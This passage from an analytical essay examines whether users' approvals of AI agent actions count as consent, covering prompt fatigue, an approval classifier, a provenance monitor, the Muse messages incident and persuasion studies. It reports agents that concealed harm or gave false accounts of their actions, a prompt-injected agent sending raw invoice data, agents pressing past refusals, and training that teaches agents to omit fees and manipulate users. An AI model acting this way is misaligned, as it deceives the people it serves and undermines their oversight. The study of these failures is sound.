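Each tester saw only one dangerous command, though, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Someone who clicks through everything reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads, which could account for part of the drop. The 17% seems more important. Even early in a session, five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and fatigue within the session can explain only a small share of those approvals.

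### How much the test proves

Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result in the post announcing that the product would become the default. The post doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or whether the classifier was especially good at recognising commands of that kind. Chance is a minor worry, because with more than a thousand testers the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points.

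The artificial setting is a bigger problem, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. In one earlier experiment that Akhawe and Felt describe, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another, more than 40% said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to click through. Programmers working on their own files are therefore probably more careful than the testers. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still catch only 41%, less than half of what the classifier caught.

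The classifier may also do worse outside the test. It missed 17% of the 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, compared with 11% in the test. Anthropic concluded from the 17% that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users had chosen their own mode, and those with the riskiest work may have preferred to approve each action themselves. A model also graded the sessions. The comparison supports the experiment's result but adds little evidence.

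Ordinary people did far better in a smaller experiment. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. They took 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

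The participants had an easier job because they had no other work to do, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the requests deserved suspicion. Not all the approvals were mistakes, either. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome. When an agent asks to do something extra and the user says yes, it has her permission. Yan's 59.6% therefore isn't comparable with the 13.6%, but it shows that people can examine requests under good conditions.

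Under worse conditions, it may be quite sensible not to examine requests. Reading 1,000 of them at eight seconds each takes more than two hours. If one in 1,000 is dangerous and the reader's time is worth $30 an hour, it costs about $67 to find the dangerous one. A programmer with good backups might reasonably decide to risk approving them unread.

### How programmers say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. Most (76.6%) said they check more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something",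 which defeated the purpose of using an agent.

This is a reasonable way to ration attention, and it may work better than the tester study suggests. But people tend to overestimate how careful they are, and the testers approved most of the dangerous commands, even though survey respondents say they look out for clearly dangerous ones. The respondents were a different group from the testers, so nobody knows how they would have done in the same test.

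People also supervise agents in ways other than answering prompts. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during the work, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. Similarly, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. These users seem to have moved their attention from individual requests to the work as a whole. That can catch errors better, provided they notice in time. But it can't replace permission, because an agent that acts until somebody objects is treating silence as permission.

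Salerno and colleagues also warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since users may approve because they are tired or facing a deadline. This is a problem for any system trained on users' clicks to predict what they want. Users approve about 97% of Claude Code's prompts, so a program that always predicted "yes" would be right that often without any information about the person answering.

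### Getting people to look

Fewer prompts should mean less fatigue. Anthropic says sandboxing cut prompts by 84%, which would reduce a session of 50 prompts to eight. Based on the tester study's figures, that might keep people's catch rate near 17% instead of 5%, which is still poor. The benefit could be larger over months, because even the testers' first prompt of the day came after years of clicking through others.

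Yan's experiment gives a reason for doubt. Another group of 35 people set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But when a prompt concerned one of the seven actions outside the task, these people approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked about every action. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan couldn't establish why their approval rate was higher. An 18-action day is probably too short for fatigue to matter much.

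A better argument for cutting prompts is that people who get too many will turn them all off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes called "YOLO mode". The alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The 80 cases show what excessive prompting can lead to, but not how risky automatic approval is, since nobody counted the sessions in which it did no harm. A sandbox also protects inattentive users by limiting what the agent can damage. Anthropic points out that a sandbox takes work to maintain, and that a task needing the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

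Developers can also try to make each prompt more likely to matter. If the classifier chose which requests to show, a user would see about 49 of the 10,000. About nine of those would be dangerous, so nearly one prompt in five should be refused, instead of one in 1,000. The browser data suggest that people take warnings seriously when they are usually right. But if users answered these 49 prompts as carelessly as the testers did, they would approve most of the dangerous requests that the classifier had caught. Auto mode reduces this risk because the agent usually looks for a safer route before involving the user. The classifier never approves the most serious actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

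Reviewing whole plans looks promising because people reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of single commands, but closer scrutiny may not explain all of the difference. Rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for a better one, and a plan gives the user more to disagree with. It also comes at the start, when she is still thinking about the task. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that she would notice a dangerous step in the middle of a plan. Anthropic could test this by repeating its experiment with plans, inserting one bad step into each and counting the objections. Until then, the main reason to review plans is that people can reject an entire approach.

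Changing how a prompt looks can affect people's answers without making them read it. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* describes a redesign of browser warnings that used graphics to promote the safest choice. Many more people made that choice, but few understood the text. Such a redesign makes users safer when the prompt is meant to catch errors, but it does little for a prompt that asks for permission, because the decision is supposed to be the user's.

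Defaults have a similar effect. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, found that people who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes, remembered their choice less well and regretted it more often. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a field study with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site, fewer than 0.1% accepted cookies for every purpose when the options were off by default. A default largely decides for people who aren't paying attention, so an agent's prompts should default to refusing. Some of those refusals will be as thoughtless as the approvals, but an agent needs Maria's permission only if it is going to spend her money.

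### Whether an unread yes is consent

Suppose Maria's agent asks to send $400 to her sister, and Maria clicks Allow without reading the prompt. Whether she has consented depends partly on why she didn't read it.

She may have clicked just to clear the screen during a phone call. If so, she had no intention about the money, so on the mental view she hasn't consented. On the communicative view, her click is the kind of behaviour that can give consent, but it does so only if the company could reasonably take it as a yes.

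Or she may have decided not to read because the agent's requests have always been fine. Here she does mean to permit the sort of thing the agent normally asks about at this point. This resembles the blanket assent that Llewellyn thought people give to the small print. If she has just asked for a flight and expects a prompt about paying for it, her unread click seems to be valid consent to an ordinary fare. It doesn't cover a gift to her sister, which she had no reason to expect. An unread approval can therefore be consent, but only to what the person reasonably thought she was approving.

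The company sees the same click in both cases, so it needs to know how much a click tells it. One way to measure this is to compare how often people click Allow when they would accept the action if they understood it with how often they click when they would object:

odds after the click = odds before × P(click if she would accept) ÷ P(click if she would object)

The first probability can't be more than 1. The second is 0.864 in the tester study, assuming that the testers would have objected to the dangerous command if they had taken it in. The click therefore multiplies the odds by at most 1 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.16. If the company previously put the chance that Maria would accept at 50%, the click should raise it to no more than 54%. After 50 prompts, when people block only 5%, that limit falls to 51%.

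With a routine request, the company could be almost certain beforehand that she would accept, so it learns little from her click either. It learns least from clicks on the requests where it most needs an answer. These figures come from programmers approving commands, and people probably read a prompt about $400 more carefully than one about a file. But a company that wants to rely on clicks should measure how carefully its own users read the prompts.

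An unread yes seems to be no consent, though one might call it weak consent because it is better than nothing. The agent must either send the money or not, so at that moment Maria has either given permission or she hasn't. Clicking yes does weaken her complaint afterwards, to the extent that she is to blame. If the company asks her one clear question a month and she clicks without looking, she never authorised the gift, but she is largely to blame for the misunderstanding. If it shows her 60 prompts an hour, knowing that people stop reading, the company is mostly to blame.

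Anthropic's own figures make it hard for the company to cite a click as proof that a user accepted a dangerous command. The classifier can't give permission for the user either. For the few decisions that only Maria can make, the agent could ask her to type the amount and the recipient's name instead of clicking a button. She would be unlikely to do that by reflex, although she might still misunderstand what she was agreeing to.

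## Can people understand what they are approving?

Asking Maria to type an amount and a name makes her look at a request, but it doesn't ensure that she understands it. If a prompt reads "Run python3 setup.py?", she can study every word and still not know whether the command will install a calendar program or erase her photographs. The remedies for careless clicking don't give her that information.

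### What a doctor has to tell a patient

Medicine has three standards for what a patient needs to hear before agreeing to treatment. Under the professional standard, a doctor must say what a competent doctor would normally say in the same situation. Under the reasonable-patient standard, the doctor must say what a reasonable patient would want to know. Under the subjective standard, the doctor must say what this particular patient would want to know. For example, a concert pianist would want to hear about a slight risk of numbness in one finger, even if most people wouldn't care.

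American states are split about evenly between the professional and reasonable-patient standards, and only a few use the subjective one. According to a law guide from LSU, doctors have always talked to patients about treatment, but they object to courts deciding what they must say. In Britain, the Supreme Court largely abandoned the professional standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). An obstetrician hadn't told a diabetic woman that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth, a risk of nearly one in ten. The court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, and any risk that they should know this particular patient would think significant.

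The table applies the standards to the $400 flight that Maria's agent found.

| Standard | What the prompt would tell Maria |
| --- | --- |
| Professional | The date, airline and price, because booking prompts usually show these |
| Reasonable patient | Also that the ticket is nonrefundable and the flight lands at one in the morning |
| Subjective | Also that the plane is a small propeller aircraft, which she dreads |

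An agent can easily meet the professional standard, but that does little to help Maria. Training, licensing and lawsuits shaped doctors' habits, but agents have no comparable profession, so normal practice is whatever a few companies happen to show users.

The reasonable-patient standard is more demanding, but a company could meet it for common actions. The company could show people an approval prompt, let them decide, then reveal more facts and record which ones change their minds. This would work well for flights and payments, where the same facts matter each time, but badly for an agent that can run any command on a computer, because it will take many actions that nobody has studied.

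An agent might meet the subjective standard better than a doctor can. A doctor may have ten minutes with a patient, while the agent may have years of Maria's email, including a message telling her sister how much she hates small planes. But Maria might not want the agent searching her letters for her fears. The agent could instead ask her what she always wants to know about a flight. It seems best for the agent to make reasonable disclosures and add whatever she has asked to hear.

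All three standards assume that whoever asks for consent knows what the act involves, as a surgeon does. But an agent often proposes a command without knowing what the command will do.

### Commands that hide their effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* studies 290 reports of agents damaging or leaking files, collected from public sources, mostly bug trackers, between February 2024 and March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, approval was automatic, so there was no prompt to understand. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough about what would happen. Some reports involved both problems. The paper argues that uninformative prompts also encourage people to switch prompts off, so they may have contributed to some of the 80 as well.

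One of the study's examples is the command "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever code is in a file called setup.py. Many programs use such a file to install themselves, so the request looks routine. But the prompt shows only the file's name, and the file can contain any code. To know what she was approving, a user would have to read the file and any other code it loads. Most people couldn't do that, and a programmer who did it every time would gain little from having an agent.

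Showing people the whole command doesn't always help them understand what they are approving. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of code with its own error checks and searches, and included an option to stop asking about commands beginning with "sed -i", which edit files. Choosing that option to change one word would have given Codex standing permission for a whole class of edits.

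The agent may understand the effects no better than the person approving them. In reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%. One agent announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. People tend to report dramatic failures, so these percentages don't describe agents in general, but they are a good reason not to rely on an agent to notice what it has done.

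The study proposes showing people the effects of commands instead of the commands themselves. Its file system, YoloFS, lets a command run but holds the changes in a separate area. The user sees which files the command changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to keep the results. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes were still held for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

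This is a better basis for consent than a prediction because the user can see what she is agreeing to. But it only works for changes that software can hold back, not for actions like sending an email or reading a password. Because reading can't be undone, YoloFS still has to ask before an agent opens a sensitive file.

### Harm that builds up over several steps

An approval prompt can describe an action accurately and still omit what makes it wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Text in a supplier's note diverts the agent from the task, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

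Suppose a user has allowed an agent to send email, and the agent asks to send a file with an ordinary name to an auditor, who is the right recipient. Each step looks acceptable by itself, but the last one would send data that the user said mustn't leave. She can't tell this from the final prompt, because it doesn't show where the file came from.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. On Monday Maria might let her agent put a letter from her divorce lawyer into a folder called "House". On Friday she might let it share the folder with her accountant, who needs the mortgage papers. She would have a good reason for each approval, but together they would let the accountant read the letter.

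Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, and built a monitor to detect it. The monitor records what the agent actually does and ignores what the agent says about it. For each file z, it keeps a set L(z) of the sources that z descends from. When the agent makes a new file z′ from files z₁ to zₖ, the monitor applies the rule

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

A new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it, so the record for report.csv includes the raw invoice rows, whatever the agent calls the file. But a proper file of totals also comes from those rows, so the monitor must check how the agent made the file. It then compares the proposed action with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

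### Four ways of asking

Hossain and colleagues used the monitor's records to design an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction, lists the exact action, and summarizes the combined effect in a sentence or two. In the invoice case, it shows that the attachment contains material built from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, but the user can open the records behind each claim.

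The researchers tested the ledger against three other interfaces with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Twenty people used each interface. Each person made decisions about 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke the restriction in the scenario, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email, shared documents and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
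| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and a log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

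Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 27 between the short description and the log, but only by another 10 between the log and the ledger, which presented the same facts in a more useful order. Some of the larger drop may have occurred because the log showed the restriction, which the first two interfaces did not. A real user who had set the restriction that morning would probably remember it, so she might do better than these volunteers with a short prompt.

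The ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as task length, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference or even slightly increased them. They describe the results as exploratory and did not preregister the study, which would have meant publicly committing to an analysis before seeing the data. The evidence for an effect on time is slightly stronger, because its interval just excludes zero.

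The ledger also didn't help with the most complex cases, where the violation depended on a connection across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. A short statement may leave out too much when data has passed through three or four files.

Better information also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, which matters a good deal when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. With the short description, they would approve 5.5 of the unsafe requests and refuse about 83 of the legitimate ones. With the ledger, they would approve 2.4 unsafe requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones, or about 19 more legitimate requests refused for each extra unsafe one stopped. However, the volunteers saw an unsafe request half the time, which probably made them suspicious. People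 who rarely saw one would refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

Without human help, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. When it blocked suspicious actions automatically, malicious runs in which one agent did something unauthorised fell from 52 of 120 to 6. The agent also finished slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 100 of 120 instead of 104. However, the monitor needs a complete record. When the researchers removed part of the record, the monitor detected 51 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. Violations it misses won't appear in the ledger either.

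These results suggest that the agent shouldn't ask about the invoices. The user has already refused to let the raw rows leave, and asking again only gives her a chance to say yes by mistake. If the monitor is confident, it should block the email and tell her why. It should ask her when the record is incomplete, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, or when her instructions are unclear. For example, "summary totals only" leaves it unclear whether the auditor may see a total for each supplier.

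### Whether an agent can explain itself

A user can ask her agent what it has done. Jason Aten, a technology columnist at *Inc.*, tried this in September 2026 after installing Muse on a Mac mini and an iPhone. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Muse had sent him a notification suggesting that his text conversation with his podcast co-host about the new iPhones would make a good column. It also mentioned a message from his editor about a Monday deadline. Aten remembered refusing to give Muse access to his messages.

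Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that when Aten asked Muse how it knew, Muse said its Mac app could see incoming notifications but that it had no access to his chat histories. Aten then found that Muse had synced his Messages database as far as row 187,462. A row number isn't a count of messages, but Muse would hardly have reached that row by reading a few notifications.

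Meta denies that Muse read anything without permission. According to NDTV Profit, the company says Muse can read messages only after the user has switched on both a Mac setting called Full Disk Access and Muse's own Messages connector. Singleton, the Meta executive who had responded to Robb, added that even a bug in the app couldn't bypass these protections. He also said that Muse's account about notifications was inaccurate.

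Aten replied that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse wasn't in the Mac's list of apps with that access, according to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) quotes Aten as saying that he had declined to connect Messages but later found the connection enabled. Heer still finds Aten's account of the circumstances unclear.

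The best independent evidence favours Meta. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, describes adding test code to his own Mac app to see whether it could read the Messages database. The Mac blocked it. When he tried to go through another program that did have access, the Mac displayed a warning, and Aten would surely have noticed one like it. But Reece tested only his own computer. Without an expert examination of Aten's Mac, a forgotten permission, a misleading settings screen and a bug all remain possible. It seems most likely that Aten forgot or misunderstood a permission he had granted.

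Aten and Meta agree that Muse's explanation was wrong, but it was not necessarily a lie. A language model asked how it learned something produces a plausible answer from the text available to it, which may not include a record of what the surrounding software did. An agent can therefore mislead its user about its own actions even if nobody designed it to slant its answers.

A record made by separate software is much better evidence. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises users an audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do. If that trail covers the syncing of messages, and the model can't write to it, Aten should have been able to check it instead of asking Muse. A model can still usefully put such a record into plain language, as long as the user can open the original entries. It can also give a reason for proposing an action, which a log of commands won't show, but the user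 should treat that reason as a claim, not a record.

Even if Meta is right that Aten switched on Full Disk Access, he may not have understood what he was allowing. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, explains that the setting opens every file on the computer, including mail, messages, browser data and backups. An app can't switch it on for itself, so the user has to do it deliberately in the Mac's settings. But "disk" suggests documents, and someone could easily grant access without realizing that it covers the texts he sends from his phone.

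The Mac's Full Disk Access setting also gives people no way to allow less. Tsai (2026) develops a Mac spam filter that needs to read mail. *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* explains that the filter must request access to everything else as well, and that users can't see what it does afterwards. In October, Apple announced that it would require "very explicit user action" before an app gets this access, according to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*. Extra steps may make people stop and think, but people would understand more if the screen listed what an agent could read and let them allow access to mail alone.

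### How much understanding consent needs

People validly consent to surgery without understanding its details, so perhaps Maria doesn't need to understand the commands she approves. A patient who agrees to have her appendix out may not know where it is or how the surgeon will close the wound. Studies regularly find that patients misunderstand even basic facts that doctors have explained to them. If patients had to fully understand those facts for their consent to be valid, much of ordinary medicine would be wrongful.

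Some philosophers set a low standard for how much a person must understand to give valid consent. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich hold that a patient must understand only that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is being asked to consent to. In their view, the doctor must take reasonable steps to disclose the purpose, risks and alternatives, but the consent can be valid even if the patient doesn't understand them.

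Dougherty argues in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) that consent can be invalid even when a person understands what he is agreeing to. He imagines a patient who signs a form for the removal of his prostate. The surgeon hasn't told him that the operation will make him sterile, which he isn't willing to accept. The patient understands that he is consenting and what the surgeon will remove, but his consent is invalid. Dougherty's explanation is that if someone has a duty to help another person decide, and her choice results from his failure to do so, he can't use that choice to justify what he does to her.

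It matters whether the silence caused the consent. If the patient would have agreed anyway, the surgeon was negligent in keeping quiet, but Dougherty's principle doesn't make the consent invalid. Similarly, if a prompt omits that a flight is on a propeller plane and Maria wouldn't have cared, her approval can stand. It can't stand if she would have refused and the company had a duty to tell her.

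On this view, the comparison with surgery excuses much less ignorance than it seems to. Maria doesn't need to read the commands, just as a patient doesn't need to know about the stitching, because those details wouldn't change their decisions. But raw invoice rows in an attachment matter to Maria as sterility would matter to a patient. She wanted to avoid sending them, and she approved the email only because the prompt didn't mention them. A patient can also rely on a surgeon who knows a lot and has to answer for mistakes, whereas it's possible that neither Maria nor the agent knows what "python3 setup.py" will do.

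Dougherty's view and the minimal one differ on that last case. Suppose the script deletes Maria's photographs, and neither the company nor the agent could reasonably have known that it would. On the minimal view, her consent may be valid, because she knew she was approving a script and the company had disclosed what it could. Dougherty also requires that the person be in a good enough position to decide, even if the other party can't put her there. By that standard, Maria's consent to running the script may be invalid even though nobody failed in a duty to her. This seems the better answer, because it lets us say that the company isn't to blame without saying that Maria gave permission for what happened to her photographs.

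A company could object that people sometimes agree to things they can't describe. Dougherty himself points out that someone seems able to consent to a surprise without knowing what it will be. Maria could tell her agent to book her a mystery weekend for under $400, and she would have no complaint if it sent her to a town she had never heard of. But she would know she was agreeing to a surprise, and roughly what kind. A prompt to approve an unfamiliar script could offer her a similar choice by stating plainly that nobody has checked what the script does and that it can access her photographs. She might accept that risk if she had a backup, or otherwise ask the agent to run the script on a copy first.

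## Is consent valid when the agent can influence the answer?

A company can instruct its agent to warn Maria that nobody has checked a script, but an agent that writes its own approval requests may get more approvals by leaving the warning out. Suppose she asks her agent to cut her electricity bill, and it finds a supplier that would save her $12 a month on a two-year contract, with a $200 fee for leaving early. The agent could tell her the saving, the length of the contract and the fee, or it could just write "You're overpaying by $144 a year. Fix this now?" It also chooses when to ask, and whether the switch goes ahead if she doesn't reply. If the agent can predict which of these choices will get her to say yes, it is unclear how far her answer counts as consent.

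### Deception about a deal-breaker

*Sex, Lies, and Consent* (Dougherty, 2013) describes someone who agrees to have his hair dyed chestnut brown by a person who conceals that the dye is pink. The pink is a deal-breaker, a feature that makes him unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. He didn't validly consent to what happened, because he permitted only the brown dye.

Dougherty uses this example to defend the controversial claim that it is seriously wrong to get someone to have sex by lying about anything that would have been a deal-breaker. Dougherty argues that such a lie makes her consent invalid, and that sex without valid consent is always seriously wrong. Most people think it very wrong to impersonate a woman's husband to have sex with her, but only slightly wrong to lie about one's job. On Dougherty's view, both lies invalidate her consent if the truth would have changed her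 decision. A lie that makes no difference to her decision, such as pretending to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation, leaves her consent valid.

*Deception and Consent* (Dougherty) describes several accounts that are more lenient. The table applies them to the prompt that omits the $200 fee, assuming the omission leads Maria to believe there is no fee.

| Account | Deception defeats consent if it | Maria's consent to the switch |
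| --- | --- | --- |
| Deal-breakers | Hides something that would have made her refuse | Invalid if the fee would have put her off |
| Nature of the act | Misrepresents what she is agreeing to, not just her reasons for agreeing | Probably valid, since she knows she is changing supplier |
| Expectations | Is of a kind that people don't expect | Depends on how common hidden fees are |
| Duties of disclosure | Hides something the other party had to tell her | Invalid if the company had to mention fees |

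The second account comes from Anglo-American law, and its main difficulty is deciding how to describe the act. The prompt was accurate if Maria agreed to "a new supplier", but not if she agreed to "a new supplier she can leave for free". Under the third account, oddly, hiding fees becomes more acceptable as more companies do it. The fourth is reasonable, but someone still has to decide what companies must disclose, and the best reason to make them disclose a fee is that knowing about it would change many people's minds.

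*Consent and Deception*, a reply to Dougherty, argues that deceptions vary in seriousness and that some needn't seriously undermine consent. But Dougherty can accept that the seriousness of the wrong depends on the right at stake, since he thinks our rights over our bodies are more stringent than our rights over our lawns. Switching Maria's electricity supplier without valid consent would be wrong, but not gravely wrong.

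The deal-breaker account seems more convincing for agents than for romance or trade. By convention, a seller may bluff about the lowest price she would accept, because buyers know her interests oppose theirs. Maria's agent is supposed to be working for her, so the convention doesn't permit it to bluff her.

Maria's consent can be invalid without any intention to deceive her. Dougherty defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief, which may seem to rule out deception by an agent. But her consent also fails if the company neglects a duty to inform her, as the surgeon did by not mentioning sterility. The company can neglect that duty just by training its agent carelessly.

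### Influence that hides no facts

Now suppose the agent sends Maria the full prompt, including the fee, but chooses to send it at 11:30 p.m. because she agrees to more when she is tired. It has told her nothing false and left nothing out, but this is closer to manipulation, which means getting a decision by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. It usually works by exploiting a weakness, and it is more worrying when it targets one person's particular weaknesses. The late prompt meets this definition, since Maria will probably assume that the agent is asking now because it has just finished its search. The prompt also exploits a weakness particular to her.

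The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is hard to say what an influence must reveal to avoid being hidden. A government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets doesn't explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and his co-writers reply that people can tell roughly why the pictures are there, and that this is enough. By that standard, Maria's agent doesn't have to explain to her how people make decisions, but it mustn't pick an hour for a reason she would never guess.

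Open pressure is harder to classify. The agent could tell Maria that her sister will be hurt if she refuses to pay for a visit. On the hidden-influence account this isn't manipulation, because she can see the appeal to guilt and weigh it. That seems fair if the agent makes the appeal once. But if it asks again after each refusal, with a sadder message each time, her eventual yes may show only that she is worn out. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the programmer couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusals.

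An agent that sets the default can proceed without getting an answer. If the switch goes ahead tomorrow unless Maria objects, the agent benefits when she doesn't open the message. But her silence isn't consent, so there is no consent for manipulation to invalidate.

For wording and timing, a useful test is whether Maria would have given the same answer to a plain request at a reasonable hour. If so, her consent can still be valid, even if the company behaved badly in trying to influence her.

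### How training can favour the misleading prompt

An agent can learn to use the misleading prompt without anyone intending it. As a made-up example, suppose a company tests both prompts on similar groups of 100 users. In each group, 40 would want the new contract if they knew about the fee, and 60 would not.

| | Prompt that states the fee | Prompt that omits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approvals from the 40 who would want the contract | 38 | 39 |
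| Approvals from the 60 who would not | 6 | 45 |
| Total approvals | 44 | 84 |

The company wants an agent that completes tasks. It lets the agent use each prompt half the time, keeps the runs that end in a completed switch, and trains the agent to imitate them. Of every 128 such runs, 84 used the prompt without the fee, so after one round the agent uses that prompt about 66% of the time. If the approval rates stay the same, each round multiplies the odds of the misleading prompt by the same amount:

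odds after n rounds = (84 ÷ 44)ⁿ

After five rounds, the agent omits the fee 96% of the time. Nobody has told it to mislead anyone, and the training data doesn't label any prompt as misleading. The company sees approvals almost double, but 39 of the 40 extra approvals per 100 users come from people who would have refused if they had known about the fee.

The company could subtract points whenever a user complains. If every misled user complained, a penalty slightly larger than the reward for one approval would make the honest prompt score higher. If only one in ten complained, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the reward. The agent could also learn to prevent complaints, for example by describing the exit fee as normal when a user asks about it.

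Whether such an agent intends to deceive depends on what intention means for software. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal account, without mentioning conscious thought, in which an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome helps it achieve its goal. Here the wording causes Maria's false belief, the belief leads to her approval, and the approval earns the reward, so her false belief meets both conditions, though they aren't sufficient for intention. Even if the agent intended nothing, the company is responsible once it knows why approvals have risen.

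Williams and Carroll (2024) had already produced this effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on simple ratings, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A company that checked 50 random conversations would then expect to see only one with a vulnerable user. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce manipulation, but not how often it does in products people use.

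### Evidence that models can change people's decisions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. One group of persuaders was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and were each paid for about eight hours of research. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

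The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

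In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Persuasion isn't always manipulation, and Maria might welcome 37 facts about electricity suppliers. But she couldn't check them all in one conversation, and the study gives her some reason to worry about false ones. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An agent, though, acts as soon as Maria agrees, so she will still be in the contract after the persuasion wears off.

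Shopping is closer to what agents do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or one of five AI models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The last column shows how accurately participants identified the promoted books, with those who noticed no bias scored as zero.

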